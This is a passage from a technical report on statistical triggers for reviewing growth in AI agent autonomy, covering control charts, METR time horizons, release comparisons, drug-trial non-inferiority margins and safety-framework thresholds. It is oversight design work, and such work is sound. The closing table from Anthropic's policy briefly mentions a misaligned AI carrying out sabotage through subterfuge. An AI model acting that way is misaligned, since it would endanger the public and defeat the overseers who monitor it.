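For the longest Claude Code turns, this gives 100 × 0.693 ÷ ln(45 ÷ 25), or about 118 days. Anthropic reports the readings as "under 25" and "over 45" minutes, so the true doubling time was probably somewhat shorter. If the readings were 24 and 46 minutes, it was 107 days. The choice of percentile matters far more than this rounding, because the median turn barely changed and a rate trigger on it would have had nothing to detect.

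An estimate from two readings also depends heavily on whether either week was unusual, and the later week here fell just after the New Year holiday. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the weekly readings is better. If the logarithms are to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. The scatter around the line gives a rough idea of the uncertainty.

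The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Elsewhere in its study, Anthropic puts their length at about 42 minutes. If that was their length in mid-February, and growth had been steady until January, they had lengthened by about 22% over the previous 90 days. A trigger set at a 50% rise in 90 days would have fired in early January but stopped firing by mid-February, even though the longest turns were still about two thirds longer than in September.

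The alarm should therefore stay open until a review closes it, whatever the indicator does in the meantime. The reviewer should weigh the decline as evidence and, since Claude Code's user base doubled over the same weeks, check whether established users' longest runs had also become shorter. The decline may also have been brief. The newsletter Latent Space interpreted Anthropic's chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, although Anthropic's text mentions no rebound.

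A rebound can set off the rate trigger unnecessarily. An indicator that falls from 45 minutes to 30 and then returns to 45 has risen by 50% without reaching a new level. If a review has already accepted 45 minutes, the developer can require the indicator to exceed 45 before the trigger fires again. A sharp fall also warrants a short analyst check, because it may mean that the measurement has broken or that a faster model is finishing the same work sooner.

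### Control charts

A fixed percentage such as 15% in 30 days takes no account of how much an indicator normally varies. Control charts do. Factories have used them since the 1920s to distinguish ordinary variation from a real change in a process. The user first chooses a baseline period with no known problems and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its readings. Each new reading x then becomes

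z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

which is its distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations.

The oldest type, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, points out that the chart uses only the current reading and ignores the ones just before it. It works well for large, abrupt changes but is slow to detect small, persistent ones.

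An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces to a 1959 paper by Roberts, combines each reading with the earlier ones. The average starts at zero, and at each step

E = r × z + (1 − r) × previous E

The weight r lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller r gives older readings more influence. The alarm sounds when E exceeds L × √(r ÷ (2 − r)), where L is usually about 3. With r = 0.2 and L = 3, the limit is 1. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, an EWMA has the same long-run limits as a plain moving average of w readings when r = 2 ÷ (w + 1), so r = 0.2 corresponds to nine readings.

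A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the deviations instead. For rises, the sum starts at zero and follows

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

with an alarm when S > h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and the zero floor stops a run of low readings from hiding a later rise. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, gives k = 0.5 and h = 5 as typical settings. Since k is half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly, 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. SigmaXL adds that some statisticians recommend a larger k, such as 0.9, to avoid false alarms.

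The next table applies all of this to an invented series of weekly auto-approve shares, with a baseline mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In week 6, for example, S = max(0, 1.7 + 1.8 − 0.5) = 3.0.

| Week | Auto-approve share | z | E (alarm above 1) | S (alarm above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.8% | −0.8 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 21.2% | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
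| 4 | 22.1% | 1.4 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 21.5% | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 22.7% | 1.8 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 21.8% | 1.2 | 0.82 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 22.4% | 1.6 | 0.98 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 21.8% | 1.2 | 1.02 | 5.5 |

From week 3 the share averages about 22%. No single week comes near the Shewhart limit of 24.5%, so that chart does not trigger. The EWMA and CUSUM charts both trigger in week 9, because seven moderately high readings in a row are much less likely to occur by chance than one.

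### How long each chart takes

Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, which is the average number of readings before an alarm and is unrelated to how long an agent runs. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of 370 readings between false alarms for a Shewhart chart. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* gives 465 for a CUSUM chart, and 10.4 readings to detection in its example. The other figures in the table are standard calculations for charts that detect both rises and falls.

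| Chart | Average readings to a false alarm | To detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | To detect a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limits at 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| EWMA, r = 0.2 and L = 3 | About 560 | About 11 | About 2.4 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

A Shewhart chart would take ten months on average to detect a small, lasting rise in a weekly indicator, while an EWMA or CUSUM chart would take about ten weeks. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster at detecting a large jump, such as one caused by a new default setting, so it is worth running alongside one of the others. The EWMA and CUSUM charts perform about equally well here. An EWMA is easier to explain because it stays on roughly the same scale as the indicator, while a CUSUM makes it easier to see when a rise began.

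These settings come from manufacturing and are too cautious for a trigger that only starts an analyst check. SAS notes that a two-sided CUSUM is equivalent to two one-sided ones run together. A developer that watches only for rises will therefore get about half as many false alarms, or one in roughly 930 weeks (18 years). Any current AI product is likely to change or be retired long before then. A lower h gives earlier detection but more false alarms.

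| h, with k = 0.5 | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | Alarm in the invented series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 weeks | 6.4 weeks | Week 7 |
| 4 | 336 weeks | 8.4 weeks | Week 8 |
| 5 | 930 weeks | 10.4 weeks | Week 9 |

With h = 3, the developer would get a false alarm about every two years and detect a real shift four weeks sooner than with h = 5. That is worthwhile if checking an alarm takes two working days. With ten such charts, however, the developer should expect a false alarm about every three months.

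A CUSUM also detects the steady growth that a simple rate trigger misses, provided the developer keeps the baseline μ fixed. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes detecting gradual shifts and trends as the primary use of a CUSUM. If the auto-approve share rose from 20% by one point a month, with no other variation, a CUSUM with h = 5 would raise an alarm in week 11, when the share was 2.5 points above the baseline.

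### Aviation's alert levels

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, recommends a simple method related to the Shewhart chart. Its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) covers safety management generally, and its *Alert levels calculation* explains how to set thresholds for an indicator such as the accident rate. The alert levels for a new period are the previous period's average plus one, two and three standard deviations.

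In ICAO's worked example, the yearly rates from 2012 to 2015 are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels for 2016 are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

The arithmetic is easy to check, which helps when a regulator and many airlines have to apply the same rule. But four readings are very few. The lowest alert level in the example equals the rate in two of the four baseline years, so an ordinary year would reach it. ICAO also divides by the number of readings when it calculates the standard deviation. Dividing by one less, as statisticians usually do with a small sample, would raise the top level from 4.5 to about 4.7.

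With plenty of normally distributed data, a single reading would exceed the three levels about 16%, 2.3% and 0.1% of the time. The lowest level is therefore too sensitive to use on its own. A common solution is to act on one reading above the highest level, two in a row above the middle one or three in a row above the lowest. Three independent readings in a row would exceed the lowest level by chance only 0.4% of the time.

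The regular reset is harder to transfer to AI. A table from Tanzania's aviation regulator, TCAA, sets alert levels by the same formula, resets them every one or two years, and includes a target for the yearly average, such as a 5% improvement. An airline that meets its target gets lower alert levels after each reset, so the rule becomes stricter as safety improves. Autonomy indicators tend to rise, so resets would raise their alert levels and make the rule looser as autonomy increases.

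If an auto-approve share starts at 20% and rises by one point a month, the highest alert level after the first year would be 35.9%. The share would pass that level in the fifth month of the second year. The next reset would raise the level to 47.9%, and the share would again pass it in the fifth month. The alarm would at least recur every year, unlike one based on a three-month average. But unless someone acted on it, the developer would accept another 12 points of auto-approval as normal each year.

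### Trends and overlapping readings

The average run lengths above assume that readings are independent, that they vary around a constant mean, and that the developer knows this mean and the standard deviation exactly. Autonomy data rarely meet any of these conditions, so the real number of false alarms can be many times higher.

Even a stable product has an uncertain baseline. If a developer estimates the mean from 20 independent weeks, the estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.22 standard deviations. If it is too low by that much, the average time to a false alarm for a one-sided CUSUM with h = 5 falls from 930 weeks to about 170. A longer baseline or a larger k reduces this problem.

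Rolling averages cause a worse problem. Anthropic plots its Claude Code series as a seven-day rolling average, so neighbouring daily points share six of their seven days. One unusual day affects seven points, and a CUSUM would count it seven times. A Shewhart chart can also go wrong, because many users estimate the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring readings, and rolling averages change little from day to day. If the daily data are independent, this method underestimates the rolling average's standard deviation by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. A limit meant to be at three standard deviations is then at 1.13, and about one reading in four falls outside it instead of one in 370.

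The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per week, using only that week's data. If neighbouring weeks' figures are still correlated, the developer can predict each week from the previous one and chart the prediction errors. Alternatively, it can raise h until the chart gives an acceptable number of alarms on past data from quiet periods.

An indicator that keeps growing needs a different approach, because a chart with a fixed mean will raise an alarm and keep doing so. The first alarm is useful, but later ones add nothing, and the chart can't show whether growth has sped up. If the developer calculates the standard deviation from the growing series, the trend also inflates it and makes the chart less sensitive.

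Once a review has examined the growth, the developer can fit a line to the logarithms of the baseline readings and chart each new reading's distance from it. The CUSUM then becomes a trigger for unexpected growth. Suppose run length is expected to double every 118 days, or grow by about 4% a week, and weekly readings typically differ from the line by 4%. If the doubling time falls to 59 days, readings will move a further 4% above the line each week. The values of z will be about 1, 2, 3 and 4, and S will be 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8, so an alarm with h = 5 comes in the fourth week. If growth stays on the line, this chart never raises an alarm, however high the indicator goes, so the absolute trigger has to cover that case.

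### METR's time horizons

A growth rate can also change because of the dates and measuring instrument used. METR's time horizons are the best documented example, because METR has published its revisions in detail. It gives each model several attempts at a set of software tasks and fits the curve

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the length of the task in human working time and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t = h.

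Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. They found a doubling time of 207 days over 2019–2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Growth seemed faster from 2024, but they had little confidence in this because it rested on seven frontier models. The rate also depended on the tasks. For 2024 models, the doubling time was 143 days on METR's own tasks and around 70 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The SWE-bench figure may be too short, because it may rely on underestimates of how long the easiest problems take people.

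In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling times, in days.

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

With the new tasks, the annual growth is less than fourfold if the series starts in 2019 and about 17-fold if it starts in 2024. A trigger that fires when the doubling time is under 100 days would fire in only one of the table's six cases. The difference between rows may reflect a real acceleration, but the difference between columns comes mainly from the change of tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

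Doubling times measured over shorter periods are even less reliable. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart. Their horizons were 138 and 289 minutes on the old tasks, which implies a doubling time of about 102 days, and 214 and 320 minutes on the new tasks, which implies about 188 days. Progress between these two models therefore looks slower on the new tasks, even though the overall trend looks faster. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

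Some errors don't affect a growth rate. If METR overestimated every horizon by 50%, the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues found that errors are highly correlated between models, so they trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. But a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 did affect the growth rate. An extra term in its statistical model had made all the fitted curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models most. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

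A revision to the horizon estimates changes the growth rate more when the rate is measured over a short period. If the last horizon falls by 20% and the first stays the same, an 89-day doubling time becomes 131 days when measured over 89 days, but only 93 days when measured over two years. Anyone setting a trigger on such a series should therefore use a period that contains several doublings and recalculate the whole history after each revision.

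Other defensible choices have even larger effects. METR found that using alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did well on a few research-engineering tasks. Given this uncertainty, a developer can calculate the rate with several reasonable methods and start a review if the fastest rate passes the threshold. Imposing a restriction should require more agreement among the methods.

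METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test newer models. None is longer than 30 hours, and only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours have timings from people who completed them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated tracker, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of 2 September 2026, the latest model in the tracker was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon.

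With a rate trigger, reaching the limit of a test can be mistaken for a slowdown. If two successive models both score "at least 16 hours", the growth between them is unknown, but recording both scores as 16 makes it appear to be zero. The trigger should treat the growth rate as missing and require a review of whether another measure can replace the test. Similarly, if a product stops every run after 60 minutes, the 99.9th percentile of run length can't rise above 60 minutes, however much people delegate. The developer should then track the share of runs that reach the limit, which can continue to rise.

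## Comparing a new release with earlier versions

Suppose the auto-approve share was 20% in the month before a release and 23% in the month after. The model may have become more reliable, a new menu may have made auto-approval easier to find, or a large customer whose users auto-approve more often may have signed up. This rise may set off a version-comparison trigger, but the reviewer can act on it only if the comparison helps identify the cause.

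### Comparing releases in live use

The weakest design compares all usage before the release with all usage after it. This needs only existing logs, but it mixes the effect of the release with the effects of everything else that changed at the time. For example, the kind of work people do can change quickly. Anthropic found that fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Such a shift could lengthen or shorten runs even if the model stayed the same. Looking for a sudden jump on the release date is better than comparing two averages, but it misses effects that build up as people learn what the new version can do.

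Following the same users before and after the release removes the effect of newcomers. But these users are also gaining experience, and experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often. The developer can estimate the effect of experience from earlier users. In an invented example, established users' auto-approval rate rises from 24% to 29% across the release, while earlier users' rate rose from 24% to 27% over the same number of sessions with no release in between. If nothing else differed, the release accounts for about two of the five percentage points. Anthropic's internal figures on interventions per session are close to this design, but they cover four months in which the model, the product and the staff's skills could all have changed.

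A staged rollout with random assignment is stronger than either. The developer randomly keeps some users on the old version, gives the rest the new one and compares the two groups over the same weeks. Both groups go through the same holidays and gain experience at the same time, so any difference beyond chance comes from the release. The developer should assign whole users, because someone who switches between versions carries habits from one to the other. Where colleagues share settings, it should assign whole companies. The old version must stay available long enough for habits to change, perhaps 90 days, and keep receiving security fixes.

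Even a random rollout can't separate the parts of a release that arrive together. For that, the developer needs four random groups, as in this invented example of auto-approve shares:

| | Old default permissions | New default permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 26% |
| New model | 21% | 28% |

The new defaults alone add six points and the new model alone adds one. Together they add eight, so people respond slightly more to the new defaults when they also have the better model. A reviewer would start with the defaults. A policy that requires new tests only when a model took much more computing power to train would miss the change in defaults.

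Users can also choose between models, so the developer can compare them without a rollout. Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of actions per prompt controlled for month and model family to isolate the effect of expertise. The same kind of regression could estimate differences between models. But people may give harder jobs to the model they think is stronger, so the estimate would be weaker evidence than one from random assignment.

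### Replaying a fixed set of tasks

In a replay, the developer runs both releases on the same tasks with identical permissions, tools, time limits and scripted answers to the agent's questions, so users' behavior doesn't affect the comparison. The developer runs each task several times, because an agent may behave differently on each attempt. It can measure how often the agent stops to ask, how many actions it takes between stops and how often it tries to exceed its permissions. Measuring only the minutes between stops would be misleading if one release works faster than the other.

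Running both releases on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old release stops to ask a question on 120 of 400 tasks and the new one on 90. Both ask on 70 tasks, only the old one asks on 50, and only the new one asks on 20. The share of tasks with a question falls by 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 11.5. If each release had received a different random set of 400 tasks, the interval would have been about 1.4 to 13.6, and the developer would have needed more than twice as many tasks for the same precision.

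Replaying tasks on both versions with identical permissions isolates the effect of the model, but customers will use whatever permissions the new release gives them. A second replay with the new defaults shows what the product change adds. Neither replay shows whether people will hand over larger tasks or stop reading the output.

| Design | Model and product | Users |
|---|---|---|
| All usage before and after | Cannot separate them from each other or from outside events | Adjusting for user mix removes only differences between measured groups |
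| Same users before and after | Cannot separate them from each other | Removes newcomers, but not growing experience |
| Random staged rollout | Measures their joint effect, or each effect if separate groups receive them | Balances who the users are, and includes how they react |
| Replay | Isolates either one if the other stays the same | Leaves them out |

A developer can learn most by combining a replay with a random rollout. If the replay shows no difference but the rollout shows a large one, the cause is probably how people respond to the release, or a kind of task missing from the replay set.

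### Why statistical significance is the wrong test

The usual test asks whether chance alone could plausibly explain the difference between two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from share p₁ to share p₂, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 20% to 22%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3316 ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 sessions per group. A widely used product may collect that many in minutes. As the groups grow, the test detects ever smaller changes:

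| Sessions per group | Smallest rise from 20% that the test will usually detect |
|---|---|
| 6,500 | 2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points |
| 1 million | 0.16 points |
| 10 million | 0.05 points |

With ten million sessions per group, a change of 0.05 percentage points is statistically significant. Almost every release changes something by that much, so a trigger based on significance would go off almost every time. With only 500 sessions per group, a rise from 20% to 25% is not significant, so the same trigger would miss a change that might matter a great deal.

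The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but many people choose an approval setting once and keep it, so sessions from the same user are correlated. If each user contributes m sessions and this correlation is ρ, the required number of sessions rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.5, the 6,500 sessions become about 36,000, from 3,600 users. Anthropic's June 2026 sample of about 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, and its regressions account for this correlation.

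### Margins from drug trials

Medicine has a better-developed test for this problem. When an effective drug exists, giving seriously ill patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two margins. M1 is the existing drug's whole assumed benefit over a placebo, so a new drug that lost all of it would be no better than a placebo. M2 is how much of that benefit doctors could accept losing. In one of the FDA's examples, M2 is 40% of M1.

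A developer can use the same structure. Suppose the last fully reviewed release had an auto-approve share of 20%, and the developer has shown that its safeguards work at shares up to 25%. M1 is then five percentage points. If the developer lets a single release use 40% of that margin, M2 is two points. The new release passes without review only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the rise in share is below two points. The next table applies this rule to four invented results, treating sessions as independent.

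| Change in share | Sessions per group | Rise, with 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Within the 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 20.2% | 1 million | 0.2 points (0.1 to 0.3) | Yes | Yes |
| 20% to 21.5% | 1 million | 1.5 points (1.4 to 1.6) | Yes | Yes |
| 20% to 21% | 500 | 1 point (−4 to 6) | No | Not shown |
| 20% to 25% | 10,000 | 5 points (3.8 to 6.2) | Yes | No |

The 21.5% result matches a case FDA describes, in which a drug is demonstrably worse than the existing one but still non-inferior. The release passes, but the developer should record the rise because it leaves less room for increases in later releases. The result from 500 sessions fails for lack of data, so it makes sense to extend the rollout before opening a formal review. Failing a release for lack of data reverses the burden of proof, since a developer can no longer pass a release by collecting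 too little data to find a problem.

The sample size needed depends on how close the true change is to the margin. If the release changes nothing, about 6,300 sessions per group give an 80% chance of passing. If it raises the share by one percentage point, the same chance requires about 25,600 per group. The developer should also fix the length of the rollout beforehand, because checking every day and stopping at the first pass would let too many releases through by luck.

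EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the EU's medicines regulator, adds rules that also suit comparisons between AI releases. It strongly discourages changing a margin after the trial, and it rejects a wider margin based on benefits that researchers merely expect. Likewise, a developer should demonstrate that a new model is more reliable before using that reliability to justify a wider margin. If a sensible margin requires too large a sample, EMA wants researchers to admit that they can't show non-inferiority instead of choosing a margin they can meet.

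Careless measurement is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority test because it tends to make two versions look alike, which makes the test easier to pass. It has the opposite effect in an ordinary test for a difference. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. The same can happen in a rollout when users find a way to change versions. If 10% of each group switch, the measured difference is 80% of the true one, so a true rise of 2.4 points is measured as 1.9.

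The developer should therefore report how many users switched and correct for the dilution. It can also test the measurement by including in the replay a version deliberately altered to ask fewer questions. If the replay doesn't detect that change, its finding of "no difference" between releases has little value.

### How small steps accumulate

A margin that works for one release can fail over many. If ten releases in a row each lengthen runs by 8%, each passes a 10% margin, but together they multiply run length by 1.08¹⁰, or about 2.16. The table starts from an invented run length of 25 minutes.

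| Releases since the start | Run length | Change from the previous release | Change from the starting release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 minutes | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 29 minutes | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 31 minutes | 8% | 26% |
| 5 | 37 minutes | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 54 minutes | 8% | 116% |

Drug researchers call the equivalent problem "biocreep". A slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard for the next trial, where another slightly worse drug passes. After enough rounds, the approved drug might do nothing. Medical devices provide the closest parallel to software releases. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of biocreep when manufacturers test new generations of stents or heart valves only against earlier generations. Many of these trials allowed wide relative margins, above 1.5.

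It is less clear how often biocreep happens in practice. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, with 1,000 series for each set of assumptions. A new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's benefit. When each drug's effect stayed constant, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of the series, and in under 1% for most sets of assumptions. The standard drug's effect tended to rise and fall rather than decline steadily.

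The results were worse when the drugs' effects changed between trials. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit fell from 95% to 45% over the series, and an ineffective drug was approved in up to 16.3% of series. Larger trials reduced this only to 10.2%. In some further simulations, new drugs were on average slightly worse than the current standard, whatever that standard was. With one set of assumptions, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of these series, compared with none when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed.

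Evidence from real trials is mixed. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined 174 trials and found a median margin of ten percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes. It estimated that in the median trial, a drug that passed had a 56% chance of being at least slightly worse than the old one, assuming that 69% of all new drugs tested were worse. If only half were worse, the average chance after passing falls to 36%. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) found results for 63 completed trials, in which the new treatments were slightly better on average. It concluded that biocreep was not imminent on average, though worse treatments could still pass individual trials.

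Autonomy indicators are probably more prone to drift than drug effects. Researchers don't want a new drug to be less effective, so their errors can fall in either direction. Developers and customers, by contrast, often want agents to run longer and ask less, and each release builds on the one before. The closest match is therefore the simulation in which new drugs were slightly worse than the current standard, although its percentages depend on medical assumptions and can't be used as forecasts for software.

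### Comparing with the anchor release

The remedy is to compare each new release with the last fully reviewed one, the anchor release, as well as with its predecessor. In the run-length example, an invented 25% margin against the anchor would trigger a review at the third release, when the total rise reaches 26%. The 10% margin against the predecessor would still detect a sudden jump.

Medical researchers have proposed much the same thing. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on drugs that prevent migraine, calls for margins based at least partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials, not only on the latest comparison between two active drugs. EMA considers it scientifically ideal, where ethics allow, to run a three-group trial in which patients receive the new drug, the existing drug or a placebo. A developer could similarly run the new release, its predecessor and the anchor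 side by side. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* applies this idea to the length of treatment, testing all the lengths in one trial to avoid the biocreep that can result from testing successively shorter courses against one another. A replay can make the same kind of comparison cheaply by running every available release on one set of tasks.

Rerunning the anchor is better than relying on its old figures, because its stored run length depends on the users and tasks of its time. If today's tasks are longer, the anchor might also run longer on them. Drug researchers face a similar problem when they assume that an old drug still works as well as it did in past trials. They call this the constancy assumption, and it was the main weak point in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations.

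The anchor also needs to be measured accurately. In the simulated series where ineffective drugs were later approved, the first trial had overestimated the original drug's benefit by more than in the other series. Likewise, if the anchor's auto-approve share is normally 20% but was measured at 24% in an unusual week, a 25% margin lets the share reach 30% instead of 25%. The anchor's figure, like any baseline, should come from several ordinary weeks.

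An anchor that moves after every review can also drift. If reviewers accept a 26% rise three times in a row, the indicator doubles. The anchor should therefore move only after reviewers have tested the safeguards at the new level.

### Uncertainty in the longest runs

Margins are hardest to apply to rare long runs, where the increase in Claude Code's autonomy appeared. Among 100,000 turns, only about 100 lie above the 99.9th percentile. The number of turns above the true percentile varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so a 95% interval for that percentile extends roughly from the 120th longest turn to the 80th longest.

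How many minutes this covers depends on how quickly long turns become rarer. Suppose the number of turns longer than x minutes falls in proportion to 1 ÷ x^α. If α is 2, an assumption used here for illustration, turns twice as long are a quarter as common. With k turns above the percentile, the relative standard error is about

1 ÷ (α × √k)

With 100 such turns, the standard error is 5%, so a measured value of 45 minutes has a 95% interval of about 41 to 50 minutes. The difference between two releases has a standard error of about 7%, so two identical releases could easily differ by 10%. Even if their figures matched exactly, the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference would be about 15%, so 100 turns are too few to use a 10% margin.

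The next table gives the number of turns each release needs for an 80% chance of passing a 10% margin.

| True rise in the 99.9th percentile | Turns per release if α = 2 | Turns per release if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 430,000 | 1.7 million |
| 5% | 1.8 million | 7.3 million |

These numbers are valid only if the turns are independent. If 20 enthusiasts produce all 100 of the longest turns, the sample is closer to 20 independent observations, and the standard error rises from 5% to about 11%. The safest method is to resample whole users many times, recalculate the percentile each time and use the spread of the results as the interval.

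An early rollout will often be too small for this. If a product has ten million turns a week and 1% of users get the new version, that version produces about 100,000 turns a week. The old version has so much data that the uncertainty in its estimate hardly matters, which halves the number of turns needed from the new version to about 215,000. Two to three weeks would be enough if turns were independent and there was no true change. Meanwhile, the developer could watch the 99th percentile, which has ten times as many turns above it as the 99.9th. But a steady 99th percentile is weak reassurance, because Claude Code's turns grew mainly in the extreme tail.

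Counting the turns that exceed a fixed length, such as the longest run the developer has tested, avoids estimating a percentile and often gives a result that is easier to interpret. If the samples are the same size and turns are independent, an increase from 100 to 130 is barely statistically significant. It also means that 30 more turns were longer than any run the developer had tested.

### Continuous updates, retired models and new features

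Some products have no clear versions to compare. Anthropic notes that the efficiency of Claude Code improves daily, and hundreds of small updates could pass without anything that counts as a release. The developer can create versions by saving a snapshot of the model, its standing instructions, the tools and the default permissions every four weeks. It should also treat any change to the model, default permissions, tool access or run-length limits as a release, however small the software update. It can measure the combined effect of the updates other users receive by keeping a small random group of users on an old snapshot for 90 days.

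Retired models complicate anchor comparisons. A developer that has kept a model can still run it after withdrawing it from customers, but outside testers usually can't. For example, METR's time horizons for models released before 2023 are still based on its old set of tasks.

Before an anchor release becomes unavailable, the developer should run it alongside a current release on the same tasks. The developer can then compare later releases with the anchor indirectly, through the current release. If the current release runs 20% longer than the anchor, and a later one runs 15% longer than the current release, the total rise is 1.20 × 1.15, or 38%. Each link adds error. If every link has a standard error of 5%, the combined error is about 7% after two links and about 16% after ten, so a few links between distant releases are better than many links between neighbouring ones. The method also assumes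 that the ratios would be similar on newer tasks.

The developer should also archive the code that controlled the old agent. It could then use the code inspection proposed in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* to compare how much freedom the old and new software allow, even after the old model is no longer available. This would not show how often the old model used that freedom.

Some new features have no earlier version to compare with. If an agent can make payments for the first time, for example, its predecessor's figure is zero, so a percentage margin is meaningless. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* notes that a non-inferiority trial needs a well-established standard, and that comparing two unproven treatments usually teaches little. The developer should review such a feature before release, as it would a product with no history.

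A random rollout can still show how the feature affects other work. Suppose the developer gives the payment feature to a random half of its users, and their auto-approve share on ordinary coding tasks rises from 20% to 24%, while the other half stay at 20%. The feature has changed how people supervise work unrelated to payments. Looking only at people who chose to use the feature would not establish this, because they may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

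## What triggers existing safety frameworks and laws contain

The three leading company frameworks, the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and the California and New York laws do not require a review because usage or granted autonomy has been rising. Most of their triggers concern what a model can do, and developers check them around the time they finish or release a model. A few depend on use. The EU code requires a developer to update its risk assessment when a model's use has changed materially, and Anthropic's policy covers any internal model the company deploys for large-scale autonomous research. But neither condition has a numerical threshold, so each developer decides when its own model has met it.

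### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its first section lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and the other two relate more closely to autonomy. Section 3.1 adds rules on when the company must publish a new risk analysis.

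| Trigger | Indicator | Baseline | Threshold | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Reliance on the AI, its access to sensitive assets and its capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge | None | It could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk |
| Automated research, by substitution | Ability to replace research staff | Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers | All of them, at no more than five times the cost | External review of any heavily redacted Risk Report; delay only in certain competitive situations |
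| Automated research, by acceleration | Pace of AI progress | The expected pace, and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI | Twice both | The same |
| Public release | Capability | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | "Significantly more capable" | Publish an analysis of the new model |
| Internal deployment | Risk from misalignment or automated research | The same | Significantly greater risk | Publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding |
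| Calendar | Time since the last Risk Report | Date of that report | 3–6 months | Publish a new Risk Report |

The first row is the only threshold in the table that a model could cross without changing. An existing model could cross it if Anthropic's staff came to rely on it for more sensitive work and gave it wider access. However, the policy includes no measure of reliance or access, and no baseline for either.

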